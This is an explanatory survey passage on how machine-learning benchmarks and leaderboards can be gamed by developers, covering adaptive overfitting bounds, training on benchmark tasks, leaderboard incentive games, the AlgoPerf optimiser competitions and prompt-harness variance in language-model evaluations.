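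*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) analyses a remedy that needs no new questions. Developers rank their own models, and the leaderboard stops any model from scoring above one that its developer ranked higher. If the developer ranks $a$ above $b$, the corrected score of $b$ is the lower of the two measured scores. If a developer must submit this ranking before seeing any results, the highest corrected score among its 27 equal variants is that of its top-ranked variant. That score is a single draw, so the expected gain disappears.

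However, developers may have a reason to misstate the order. For example, a company might be unable to win the overall leaderboard but have a chance of winning a separate one for open models. If it honestly places a stronger closed model above its open one, an unlucky score for the closed model will also lower the open one's standing. The paper therefore also considers a version that overrides the developer's order once there are enough votes to rank the models confidently. The incentive to enter many variants is smaller by then anyway, because more votes mean less noise.

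### Repeated use of one test set

The best-of-K formula assumes that the developer makes all the variants before seeing any scores. In that case a test can judge a surprising number of models. For $k$ models fixed in advance and a test of $n$ questions, a standard bound gives

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 10,000 questions and 1,000 models, all the scores are within about 2.3 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence. This bound no longer applies if developers look at one score before building the next model, as they normally do. According to *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), the possible error on an ordinary leaderboard that reports every score then grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log k}$, where $k$ is the number of models.

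Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, constructs an attack that needs only yes-or-no answers. Suppose a program can sort test cases into 200 groups that are equally common in the world. A test of 1,000 cases will contain about ten from each pair of groups, but seldom exactly five of each. The developer submits a program that does 10 points better than a baseline on group 1 and 10 points worse on group 2, and learns only whether it beat the baseline overall. The answer reveals which group has more cases in the test. After repeating this for all 100 pairs, the developer builds a final program that does 10 points better than the baseline on the group with more test cases in each pair and 10 points worse on the other. Its true score equals the baseline's, but its measured score is about 2.5 points higher.

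Gallego also proves a limit on what any strategy of this sort can achieve. Let $N$ be the number of test cases, $B$ the range of possible scores, and $k$ the total feedback in bits, where one yes-or-no answer is one bit. With probability at least $1-\beta$, no submitted program's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

The attack produces inflation of the same order, $\sqrt{k/N}$, so a better proof could tighten the bound only by a constant factor. Gallego checked the argument in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

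$k$ depends on how much information each score reveals as well as on the number of submissions, so a rule can lower it by making scores less detailed. Suppose a developer submits 100 times to a test of 10,000 questions. If the test's owner returns percentages to one decimal place, each score carries about ten bits, and the bound on inflation is about 19 points at 95% confidence. If the owner reveals only whether each entry beat the previous best, the bound falls to 6 points. A rule that fixes the prompt or the learning rate leaves $k$ unchanged unless it also leads developers to submit less often.

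This bound guarantees nothing for small tests. Gallego's own set-up, in which language models improved programs for graphics chips, had ten rounds and three test configurations. Even with one bit of feedback per round, $r$ is 1.33 times the range of possible scores. Guaranteeing accuracy to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 with the detailed feedback that the models received. A bound this loose doesn't show that scores were inflated, but 16 of the 53 apparent improvements failed to carry over to a configuration that the models had not been scored on.

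The attack works only if programs can recognise test cases. They often can, because the harness passes them the size and type of each problem. Gallego proves that recognition stops helping when there are so many possible cases that each has a negligible probability. This favours drawing tests from a very large space of problems rather than from a short, guessable list.

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, limits the feedback itself. The owner chooses a step size $\eta$ and compares each submission's error rate with the best one published so far. If the new error rate is lower by more than $\eta$, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the old number stays. A developer who submits fifty slight variations therefore usually learns nothing about which was luckiest. At every moment, with high probability, the published best differs from the true error rate of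 the best submission so far by at most

$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right),$$

for $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases. The proof works by counting. An error rate can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so there are relatively few histories of feedback that a developer could ever see, and the test only has to be accurate for the models that appear in them. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can beat an error of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

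The theorem holds for any number of submissions and whatever developers do between them, so it is far more general than a tuning cap. But its worst-case guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 10,000 cases, 1,000 submissions and a step of 5 points, the formula guarantees only an error below 20 points with 95% confidence. Actual behaviour is often much better. When Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from the ordinary one. Under a deliberate attack, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

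The Ladder's guarantee depends on what the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle: a researcher cares only whether a model improved on the previous best. Many developers want to know more, such as which tasks their model failed, and every extra detail is feedback. The simplest version of the Ladder also assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a team used ten accounts, the owner would need about ten times as many test cases. Blum and Hardt's alternative, which runs a separate Ladder for each position on the leaderboard, avoids this assumption. Neither version helps if the questions and answers are public, because a developer can then score its models as often as it likes without going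 through the owner.

### Training on some of the tasks

Even when the harness is completely fixed, a developer can win by training. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, assume that the benchmark's owner runs every model under one official procedure. A developer chooses some of the benchmark's tasks and trains its model on their data, which raises the model's scores on those tasks and leaves its other scores and the rival models unchanged. The paper defines a benchmark's robustness for a given model as the smallest number of tasks the developer must train on to reach first place.

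The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines the tasks. Under an arithmetic mean, the developer picks the tasks with the most room for improvement. Let $G_{(1)} \ge G_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the possible gains in decreasing order, $m$ the number of tasks, and $\Delta$ the model's distance from the highest mean. The developer needs the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)} \ge m\Delta.$$

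A model whose average score on a ten-task benchmark trails by 4 points must gain 40 points across the tasks to catch up. If it could gain 20, 15 and 10 points on its three weakest tasks, training on those three would be enough.

Mean win rate, by contrast, is the share of models that a given model matches or beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. A huge gain on one task counts for no more than a gain just large enough to pass every other model, so the developer has to improve on many tasks. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks this takes for each model on two leaderboards, MMLU (a quiz in 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of 24 reasoning tasks). They assumed that training raises a task's score to 100%. The table gives the number for the median model.

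| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU (22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 subjects (28%) | 13 tasks (54%) |
| Median score | 23 subjects (40%) | 12 tasks (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 subjects (51%) | 12 tasks (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 subjects (78%) | 22 tasks (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks. A model ranked in the middle on MMLU could reach first place by training on little more than a quarter of the subjects if models are ranked by mean score, but would need to train on almost four-fifths if they are ranked by mean win rate.

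Strong models matter more than middling ones because their developers have the most to gain from a small increase in score. When models are ranked by mean score, 14% of the MMLU models could reach the top with five subjects or fewer. When they are ranked by mean win rate, only 5% could. That is one model out of 22, so it must be the one already in first place. These percentages are very uncertain because there are so few models from so few developers. The 95% interval for the 14% is 0 to 32%.

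Choosing the cheapest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This difficulty offers no protection in practice, because Gordienko and colleagues found exact solutions for both leaderboards with standard optimisation software, and a developer could do the same.

The paper acknowledges that perfect scores after training are a generous assumption, and training on leaked data can also make a model worse at other tasks. Both suggest that a real developer would have to train on more tasks than the table gives. However, MMLU's subjects share a question format, so practice on a few may well help with the rest. The formal model rules this out, but it could reduce the number of tasks needed. The ordering of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the individual numbers.

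Mean win rate has another weakness, which the calculation excludes by holding the set of rivals fixed: a model's win rate depends on which other models are present. HELM, a suite of language-model tests from Stanford, originally ranked models by mean win rate, but a 2025 version switched to mean scores partly for this reason. Leaderboards that rank models by people's preferences between pairs of answers have a similar problem. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) added ten copies of whichever model was most favourable to a given competitor, and the competitor usually rose by one to seven places, though one rose from 19th to 4th. An owner who adopts mean win rate to resist training on the tasks therefore also needs a rule about who may enter models, and how many.

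### When competition produces a true ranking

All of these results hold the rivals still while one developer acts. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, let everyone respond to everyone else. In their game, developer $i$ has a model with real ability $\theta_i$, which the benchmark's designer cannot see, and chooses an amount $e_i$ of benchmark-specific training. The score is $v(\theta_i, e_i)$. The developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the training:

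$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i).$$

The cost must rise at least in proportion to effort. Scores must increase with ability, and extra training must have diminishing returns. Matching a stronger model's score must not get easier for a weaker model as scores rise.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, if the competition reaches a Nash equilibrium, the models are ranked by real ability and no developer does any benchmark-specific training. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no developer could do better by changing only its own effort. The proof covers only equilibria in which each developer picks a definite amount of effort rather than randomising.

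An equilibrium may not exist, however. Let $e_r$ be the training that the model in place $r$ would need to overtake the one directly above when nobody else trains. An equilibrium exists exactly when

$$c(e_r) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

for every place below the first, so that overtaking never pays. Suppose instead that first place is worth 10 units more than second, and that the second-placed developer can take the lead for 4. It does so. The original leader, whose model is better, then retakes first place at a lower cost. The challenger's 4 units are now wasted, so it would do better to spend nothing, after which the leader can stop spending too, and the cycle starts again. At any given moment the ranking may be wrong.

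According to the theorem, then, large differences in reward between neighbouring places cause the problem, although parts of the paper's text say that small differences do. Chen and colleagues also say that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium, which goes further than the evidence because they didn't measure the rewards or costs on any real leaderboard. Their claim is plausible where scores are close together, as on very easy or very hard benchmarks, because overtaking then takes little effort.

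The proposed remedy, tune-before-test, is nearly the opposite of a ban on tuning. The benchmark designer trains every submitted model on the same amount of benchmark-specific data before scoring it. Developers gain less from training for the test beforehand, because every model gets similar practice and further training brings ever smaller improvements. With enough shared training, overtaking a better model takes more effort than it is worth, and the game has a single equilibrium, in which the models are ranked correctly.

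Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, using size as a stand-in for ability. Without shared training, 18 extra steps (144 examples) were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of shared training, the estimate rose to 384,668 steps. The direction of the effect is believable, but the experiment covered only 3,000 steps, so the larger figure is extrapolated from fitted curves. The five models also probably had similar earlier training, whereas competing companies' models may differ greatly in how much they have had.

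The game treats ability as a single number. Chen and colleagues can extend it to several abilities by giving each a weight, but which model counts as best then depends on the benchmark's weights. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) use a model in which developers divide their investment among several abilities, such as mathematics and coding. In data from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), they found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept their particular strengths. Two leaderboards with different weights could therefore rank the same models differently without any gaming.

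Raman and colleagues also found that scores at the top of the leaderboard are getting closer together. In Chen and colleagues' game, smaller gaps make overtaking easier and a stable ranking less likely. But stability also depends on the form of the reward. In Raman and colleagues' game, developers care about their win rate, so a slight improvement brings a slight benefit rather than a sudden jump in rank. That game has an equilibrium if returns to investment diminish fast enough. It can't show whether the resulting ranking reflects real ability, because all investment in the game produces real ability.

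Chen and colleagues' analysis of incentives leaves out noise and uncertainty about rivals, and they name both as future work. They also concede that shared training costs money and may blur the difference between what a model can already do and how quickly it adapts. A practical obstacle is that the designer can train a model only with access to its weights or to a fine-tuning service. A company that sells access to a closed model would have to provide one of these or carry out the shared training itself, in which case the designer would need a way to check that the company had done no more than its share.

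## Experiments on optimisers and the AlgoPerf competitions

Tune-before-test is still only a proposal. Researchers have tried limits on tuning for longer in work on optimisers, where a dispute about how much to tune led to a competition with a fixed tuning budget.

### Search spaces that changed the ranking

In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam produced less accurate models than plain SGD on every task they tried. Two years later, the DeepOBS paper, which introduced a benchmark suite for optimisers, found no single best method. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that neither study had done much tuning. Wilson's group had tuned the learning rate and how it shrinks during training, while the DeepOBS group had tuned only the learning rate. Both had left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults.

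There was a mathematical reason to distrust these results. Like SGD with momentum, Adam steps along a running average $m$ of past gradients, but it also divides each weight's step by $\sqrt{v}+\epsilon$, where $v$ is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. If $\epsilon$ is very large, it swamps $\sqrt{v}$, and Adam's step becomes

$$\frac{\alpha\, m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\epsilon}\, m,$$

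which is a momentum step with learning rate $\alpha/\epsilon$. Momentum in turn becomes plain SGD when it keeps nothing of the past gradients. With enough tuning, then, Adam can't do worse than either of them, and an experiment in which it does worse must have missed Adam's good settings.

Choi and colleagues repeated parts of both comparisons. Using Wilson's code and learning-rate search, they reproduced the original result on an image-classification task, with Adam behind. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimisers reached nearly the same test error. The DeepOBS rankings changed more. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam lost to momentum on one image task, and plain SGD did slightly better than both on a model trained to predict the text of *War and Peace*. When they tuned every hyperparameter, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD on both tasks.

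Most software sets $\epsilon$ to about $10^{-8}$ to prevent division by zero. In the main experiments by Choi and colleagues, the best values across four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude. Their best result for ResNet-50 came from a variant of Adam with $\epsilon = 9{,}475$, which a search near the default would miss. Choi and colleagues chose their search spaces after preliminary runs, sometimes discarding a poor choice and starting again, and they say this effort is hard to quantify.

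When the tuning budget is small, a wider search space can give worse results than a narrow one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) compared two search spaces for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The broad space contained all of the narrow one, so with unlimited trials it could not have done worse. Dahl and colleagues ran 100 settings from each space and simulated a budget of 20 trials by repeatedly drawing groups of 20 from the results. The narrow space gave better median results on all eight tasks. For one image classifier, the median error was 22.0% with the narrow space and 23.6% with the broad one.

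The broad space did worse because most of it was not worth searching. On the logarithmic scale that both searches used, the narrow ranges for the learning rate and weight decay cover about a tenth of the area of the broad ones. About two of 20 trials in the broad space would fall in the narrow region, and five independent trials would all miss it about 60% of the time.

A researcher who introduces an optimiser usually also decides how to tune the older one it is compared with. Leaving out a hyperparameter can make the older method look weak, as in Wilson's comparison, and so can searching too wide a range of values for the available budget. Neither choice would look suspicious in a published paper, and the researcher may not notice the effect. Cooper and colleagues' theory of deceptive tuning describes this freedom.

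The goal of the tuning also matters. Dahl and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with schedules of 186,666 and 233,333 steps and got median errors of 22.7% and 22.6%, a gap that is hard to distinguish from the variation between runs. If the longer schedule came from someone else's paper that tuned for accuracy, a researcher could match its error with the shorter one and report a 20% saving in training time, even if the new optimiser contributed nothing.

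### AlgoPerf's two rulesets

An MLCommons working group developed AlgoPerf, which, like MLPerf, measures the time to a target quality. Unlike MLPerf's closed division, it fixes the hardware and lets the training method vary. The first competition had eight tasks, called workloads, including speech recognition, translation and the prediction of molecular properties.

Dahl and colleagues addressed the search-space problem by having each team choose the search space for its own method and submit it as part of the entry, so nobody can weaken a rival's method by tuning it badly.

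The external-tuning ruleset uses the capped search described earlier, with five trials per task from the team's single search space and only the fastest counted. The organisers pick the settings by quasirandom search, which spreads points more evenly than independent draws would. They repeat the procedure in five studies, each with a different random seed for the model and the order of the data. This simulates five people who can each run one batch of five trials in parallel. The organisers then take the median of the five results, so an entry has to succeed in at least three studies to get a time.

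A team may submit a list of five exact settings instead of a search space. The original design allowed 20 trials, and Dahl and colleagues worried that a team could list the best setting for each of the eight tasks. The organisers cut the number to five before the competition, mainly to reduce computation, so a team can no longer list a separate setting for each task.

Under the self-tuning ruleset, the organisers run an entry once in each of five studies, without separate trials, and again take the median. An entry may adjust its own hyperparameters while it trains, or try several settings in turn, but the time this takes counts as training time. To compensate, the first competition gave self-tuning entries three times the maximum training time of external-tuning ones.

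### What entrants may change

An entry to the first competition consisted of four functions, one each to update the model's weights, set up the optimiser's memory, select the training examples and set the batch size. Entries under external tuning also included a search space or list. The batch size was the only setting entrants could choose separately for each task, because methods differ in how much memory they need. The benchmark's code did everything else, including the timing.

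The line between a training method and a model isn't always clear. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Entrants may adjust its strength in models that already use it, but may not add it to others. The rules also forbid identifying a task from the shapes of its weight matrices and looking up settings prepared for it. Dahl and colleagues doubted that any written rule could cover every such trick, so they left unclear cases to a "spirit jury" that judges whether an entry would do something reasonable on an unfamiliar task.

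The first competition also had held-out tasks. The designers had written three variants of each of the eight tasks, with small changes such as a different activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input). After the entries were final, the organisers drew one variant for each of the six data sets. An entry that failed on a variant, or took more than four times as long as the fastest entry, lost its credit for the corresponding original task. All the variants were public, but entrants did not know which ones would be drawn.

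### How the score works

AlgoPerf scores each entry relative to the others. For entry $s$ on task $w$, let $r_{s,w}$ be its training time divided by the fastest entry's time. The performance profile $\rho_s(\tau)$ is the share of tasks on which $r_{s,w}$ is at most $\tau$. The score is the average height of this profile between 1 and 4:

$$B_s = \frac{1}{3}\int_1^4 \rho_s(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

A task with ratio $r$ counts towards the profile only from $\tau = r$ onwards, so it earns $(4-r)/3$ of a point. The score is the average over all tasks. The fastest entry on a task earns a full point, and one that takes twice as long earns two-thirds. An entry that takes four times as long earns nothing, as does one that never reaches the target. An entry that takes twice as long as the fastest on every task therefore outscores one that is fastest on half the tasks and earns nothing on the rest.

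Dahl and colleagues used this score to test their own baselines under the 20-trial rules, and the search space again affected the results. NadamW, which adds a different form of momentum to AdamW, scored 0.85 with its momentum setting tuned and 0.60 with that setting fixed at the usual value. AdamW scored 0.60 whether its momentum setting was tuned or fixed, but 0.73 with a list of 20 settings. A researcher could therefore make NadamW win by tuning its momentum, or make AdamW win by comparing the list version with NadamW's fixed version. In the competition, a team that believed in either method could at least pick its best version.

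### The first competition

According to the 2025 analysis by Kasimbeg and colleagues, the first competition drew 18 submissions from ten teams, but the paper's results tables list 17 entries, two of them baselines. Scoring took more than 4,000 training runs and about 49,000 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. Some of the paper's authors had also entered the competition, and one belonged to the winning team, but the rules and code are public, so outsiders can check the results.

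Under external tuning, a team from Meta won with Distributed Shampoo. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how the gradients of different weights in a layer vary together. Shampoo took about 28% less time than the NadamW baseline, averaged over the eight tasks. It was fastest on only two tasks but reached the target on seven, and scored 0.78. CASPR Adaptive came third on average time saved, at 24%, but only eighth on score, because it got credit on just four tasks. The average penalises missed targets lightly, since it counts each one as if the entry had reached the target just as time ran out.

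Schedule-Free AdamW won under the self-tuning rules and was the only entry to beat the baseline for that ruleset, needing about 8% less time. It was also about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, although that baseline had five trials per study and Schedule-Free AdamW had one.

### Training without hyperparameters

Kasimbeg and colleagues call the self-tuning winner hyperparameter-free, which here means the user has nothing to set. The method still has a learning rate and other hyperparameters, but its makers fixed them before entering the competition.

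What the method does remove is the learning-rate schedule. Training usually ends with a very low learning rate, so someone has to decide in advance how long it will last. Schedule-Free AdamW keeps two sets of weights, $z$, which it updates at each step, and $x$, a running average of $z$. It computes gradients at a point between them,

$$y = (1-\beta)x + \beta z,$$

and delivers $x$ as the finished model. The averaging smooths out the jumps that a high learning rate causes, so the rate need not fall on a timetable.

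The entries that did more to tune themselves performed badly. One from Google ran three fixed settings in sequence and took almost twice as long as the baseline. Two versions of a learned optimiser, which its author had trained beforehand on small tasks, took more than two and a half times as long. AdamG, a method designed to need no tuning, reached none of the targets. The rules allowed automatic tuning, but both top entries used one preset configuration.

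Comparing the two rulesets gives some idea of how much extra settings help. Schedule-Free AdamW scored 0.71 under external tuning, where its makers supplied five settings. When the organisers scored the self-tuning version by the same rules, it got 0.48 with its single setting, which would have put it eighth.

### Changing the rules afterwards

The organisers also recalculated the results under other rules. When they ignored the held-out tasks, only CASPR Adaptive and Amos, in seventh and eighth place, swapped positions in the external-tuning ranking. When they left out each task in turn, Shampoo stayed first in every case except the molecular task, without which Schedule-Free AdamW would have won.

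The held-out tasks changed the scores more than the ranking. Because of them, external-tuning entries lost credit for an original task in seven cases. In six of these, the entry reached the target on the variant but took more than four times as long as the fastest competitor. Five of the six were on the molecular task, where CASPR Adaptive was exceptionally fast, and they affected the entries ranked second to sixth. Without the rule, all five entries would have scored higher, which is why their order barely changed. The published times imply that the winner's lead over the runner-up would also have shrunk, from about 0.07 to about 0.01.

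Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping the held-out tasks, which require a lot of computing and engineering and which the organisers can't prepare until the entries are final. They argued that one or two extra ordinary tasks would bring similar benefits for less work.

The paper acknowledges that the recalculation doesn't show that held-out tasks are useless. Every team wrote its entry knowing that the variants would count, and leaving them out of the scores afterwards doesn't change those entries. If that knowledge had deterred every team from overfitting, the ranking would look just as stable as if no team had been tempted. To measure deterrence, the organisers could tell only half the teams, chosen at random, that held-out tasks would count, and then run every team's entry on those tasks.

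### Version 1 and the well-tuned AdamW

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) reports the self-tuning results for version 1 of the benchmark, which uses newer hardware and adds a ninth task, training a small language model. Self-tuning entries now get one and a half times the external-tuning time limit instead of three times. The scoring uses nine public tasks and no held-out ones.

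Thirteen entries took part. A corrected Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.57, reaching the target on six tasks. The original version came third with 0.47. In some networks that rescale their internal signals using running averages, the original had suffered because it collected those averages at the weights $y$ but tested the model at $x$. Version 1's interface gives entrants more control over this step, so the corrected entry is closer to the published method. A narrow interface can therefore hold a method back as well as prevent tricks. Other details of the entry changed too, so the correction may not explain the whole gain.

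Fixing the hardware didn't remove every effect of implementation, either. With the same core hyperparameters, the corrected method ranked first in the PyTorch framework and fifth in JAX. The two versions reached the target on different tasks, probably because each framework runs some of the models faster than the other does.

The second-placed entry, which scored 0.52, was nominally AdEMAMix, a method that adds a second, much slower running average of gradients to AdamW. The entry phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the slow average never had much influence. According to the 2026 report, the entry was in effect a very well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry, which phased in the slow average early enough to matter, came twelfth with a score of 0.25. It was faster than the first at language modelling but reached only three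 targets overall.

The score for the second-placed entry is correct, since that code did train those models in those times. But a buyer or researcher who saw only the name on the leaderboard would conclude that AdEMAMix was nearly the best method available. The report says the entry reduced to AdamW by accident. The organisers discovered this by studying the code, and the tuning rules would not have revealed it. The finding also makes the other results look less impressive, because only one of the other twelve entries beat a standard optimiser with carefully chosen settings.

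### Muon and the choice of target

The ranking also depends on the quality targets. Dahl and colleagues set the original targets by giving four standard optimisers, including AdamW and NadamW, 200 trials each on every task. They then ran the best configuration 20 times and used the median result. A new optimiser that trains very quickly but levels off just short of that result gets no credit.

Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix and reshapes every update so that no direction in the matrix dominates. Its PyTorch entry came sixth and reached the target on only four tasks. The 2026 report recalculated the ranking with easier targets. With targets relaxed by 10%, for which the report gives the full ranking, Muon rose to fourth, and other entries moved more places. With targets relaxed by 12%, Muon came first.

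| Entry | Rank with standard targets | Rank with targets 10% easier |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW, corrected (PyTorch) | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | 2 | 7 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, corrected (JAX) | 5 | 1 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 6 | 4 |
| AdEMAMix with its slow average active | 12 | 2 |

The two AdEMAMix entries almost completely swap their standing, so whether the doubts about the method matter depends on how close a user needs to get to the original target. Relaxing the target by 10% also shortens training far more on some tasks than on others. The NadamW baseline reaches the easier target in about 5% of the time it needs for the standard one when predicting clicks on advertisements, compared with about 75% for language modelling.

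Muon's first place at a 12% relaxation doesn't establish the true ranking, because the organisers tried a range of relaxations after seeing the results. An advocate of Muon could choose 12%, and an advocate of AdamW could just as easily choose zero. Fixing the targets before anyone enters prevents that choice, but doesn't make the original targets right for every user.

### Tuning before submission

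Neither ruleset counts the tuning that a team does before it enters. Under external tuning, at least four entries in the first competition, including the winner and the runner-up, supplied lists of five settings, so the organisers used their five trials only to pick the best of five presets. Under self-tuning, a team may search for months and submit the configuration that worked best. The rules expressly permit this, and the published results don't include how much searching each team did.

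Preset hyperparameters can matter a lot, as the two Muon entries show. The PyTorch entry scored 0.42 and the JAX entry scored 0.28. The 2026 report investigates the gap by changing one difference at a time. Switching the framework added 0.012, and dividing the calculations more efficiently among the processors added 0.017. Replacing the JAX entry's preset hyperparameters with the PyTorch entry's added 0.109, almost four-fifths of the gap. Both entries followed a rule that allows no tuning at scoring, so most of the gap came from tuning done beforehand.

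Dahl and colleagues knew about this gap and defended it. They doubted that anyone could measure the tuning that goes into developing a method. A researcher could try 1,000 methods on a few tasks and publish the one that works "without much tuning", and readers would not see the search. They argued that such hidden tuning does no harm if the result also works on new tasks. A single configuration has to perform well on all the benchmark's tasks, so an extensive search for one might find a setting that is useful elsewhere. The rules forbid looking up a separate setting for each task because there would be no such reason to expect those settings to be useful elsewhere.

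Their experiments give this argument some support. They ran 100 settings of each of four optimisers on all eight tasks. Even with NadamW, which had the smallest gap, every setting was at least 16.9% worse on some task than the best setting for that task. For plain momentum the figure was 23.9%. An entrant who can submit only one configuration therefore loses much of the advantage of tuning to each task.

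The version 1 experiments measured the same loss in speed. Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 settings of four optimisers on the nine tasks and divided each task's time limit by the time a run took to reach the target, so a higher ratio means a faster run. For runs that missed the target, they estimated when they would have reached it, up to twice the time limit. They compared the best single setting for all nine tasks with the best setting for each task.

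| Optimiser | Best single setting | Best setting for each task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NadamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% |

NadamW ranks first if a user has to use one configuration for every task, and Muon if the user can tune for each task. With a budget of five trials or fewer, DiLoCo, which combines ordinary AdamW steps with an occasional larger correction, gives the best expected result. A ranking made under one tuning rule therefore applies to users who work under that rule, and doesn't show which optimiser is best in general.

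DiLoCo may also have done well on small budgets partly because of its search space. Its learning rates varied by a factor of about three, compared with 500 for NadamW and 10,000 for AdEMAMix. Only 1% of DiLoCo's settings failed, compared with 70% of NadamW's and 85% of AdEMAMix's. The report mentions that the optimisers have different numbers of hyperparameters, which also affects the comparison, but a narrow range around good values would produce the same pattern, as Dahl and colleagues had shown with AdamW.

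The single-configuration rule limits how closely a team can fit any one task, but a team can still fit the set as a whole, because all nine scoring tasks are public. The researchers had run all of those 100 settings on the scoring tasks, and the AdEMAMix entry that came twelfth derived from the best one. Its low rank shows that such a search doesn't guarantee a good result. But the rules still allow a richer team to search 10,000 settings, and AlgoPerf has no equivalent of MLPerf's hyperparameter borrowing.

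The best evidence that presets carry over to other tasks comes from the first competition. Shampoo's five settings reached the targets on all six held-out tasks, including one whose original version Shampoo had failed. The held-out tasks were slight variations on the original ones, and the team could have studied such variations beforehand, so the result shows only that the settings weren't brittle. Version 1 doesn't provide even that much evidence for its winner. The organisers could get stronger evidence by running the finished entries on one task that nobody had seen, such as training a diffusion model to generate images.

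## Experiments on fixed settings in language-model evaluations

AlgoPerf's rules limit how entrants train a model. Most language-model tests begin after training has finished, so their owners restrict how testers run the model, usually by using the same harness for every entry. Researchers have measured how much a model's scores change when only the harness changes. A fixed harness can't make up for differences in training, so some of them also propose training every model for the test or keeping the test secret until the models are final.

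### What a common harness fixes

For a simple question-and-answer test, the harness fixes the wording around each question, any worked examples before it and the form of the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the harness also sets the temperature, which controls how often the model picks an unlikely one. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. A token limit caps the length of the answer, including any reasoning the model writes first. If the model can act, for instance by running code, the harness also sets its tools, its memory between steps and its working time.

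*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites some extreme effects of these choices. Sclar and colleagues (2024) got accuracies up to 76 percentage points apart by changing only the prompt format. Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) moved models by up to eight places on the MMLU leaderboard by reordering the answer choices. Even at a temperature of zero, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found standard deviations of up to nine points, caused by the computing infrastructure. ARC Prize warns in its testing policy that requests sometimes time out and keep failing, especially at high reasoning levels, so it may have no score to publish for those levels.

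None of these settings changes how a model was trained, but training affects how well the model works with the harness. A prompt format that appears thousands of times in one model's training data may be absent from another's.

### How much of a score comes from the settings

Messing estimates the effect of each setting by running the same questions through many combinations of settings. Suppose a benchmark averages its score over $N$ questions, $V$ wordings of the prompt and $M$ judges, where a judge is a language model that grades the answers. The variance of the score then includes

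$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{qj}^2}{NM}.$$

The first three terms measure how much results vary between questions, prompts and judges. The last measures how much judges disagree over particular questions. With one prompt and one judge, adding questions shrinks the first and last terms but not the other two. The usual error bar counts only the variation between questions, so on a large test it can be very narrow but centered on the wrong value. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, the usual 95% interval worked reasonably well with 100 matches per model. With 2,000 matches, it contained the average over all of Messing's prompts and judges only 78% of the time.

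The size of each term depends on the test. MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Four wordings of its prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt-related terms made up only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off because they were too long. Messing excluded this wording from the analysis, but counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. A badly designed harness can therefore distort results much more than an ordinary difference in wording, and a rule that requires everyone to use that harness applies the same mistake to every model.

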